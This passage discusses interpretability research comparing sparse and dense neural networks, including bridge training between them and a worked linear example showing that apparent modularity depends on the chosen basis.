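A model trained to have clear parts shows that such parts can perform a task, but not that ordinary training produces them. OpenAI's sparse models are trained under a constraint that ordinary models don't have, which could lead them to learn different algorithms. Similarly capable dense models also made the bracket-counting error, which is some evidence that the two kinds of model share a mechanism. But a dense model could miscount brackets in a long list for other reasons.

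In preliminary work, the researchers also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them before each attention layer and each MLP. They then switched from one model to the other partway through a run, and trained the sparse model to keep the output close to the dense model's. Matching the models at every layer constrains the sparse model's algorithm more than matching only the final output. But the sparse model could still carry out each step differently, so its modules would need separate tests in the dense model.

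A clean division in one set of units also doesn't refute density in another. Suppose that a layer computes

y₁ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

y₂ = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

Both inputs affect both outputs. But if the units are the sum and the difference of each pair, the same layer becomes

y₁ + y₂ = 2(x₁ + x₂)

y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂

Now there are two separate connections. Both descriptions are exact, so neither refutes the other.

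Singular value decomposition can split any linear layer, even one with random weights, into separate parts that each map one input direction to one output direction. Finding separate parts in some set of units is therefore weak evidence of modules on its own. Nonlinear functions and later layers make separation harder to achieve, because the parts must stay separate after each neuron applies its function, and the units one layer writes must also suit the layers that read them.
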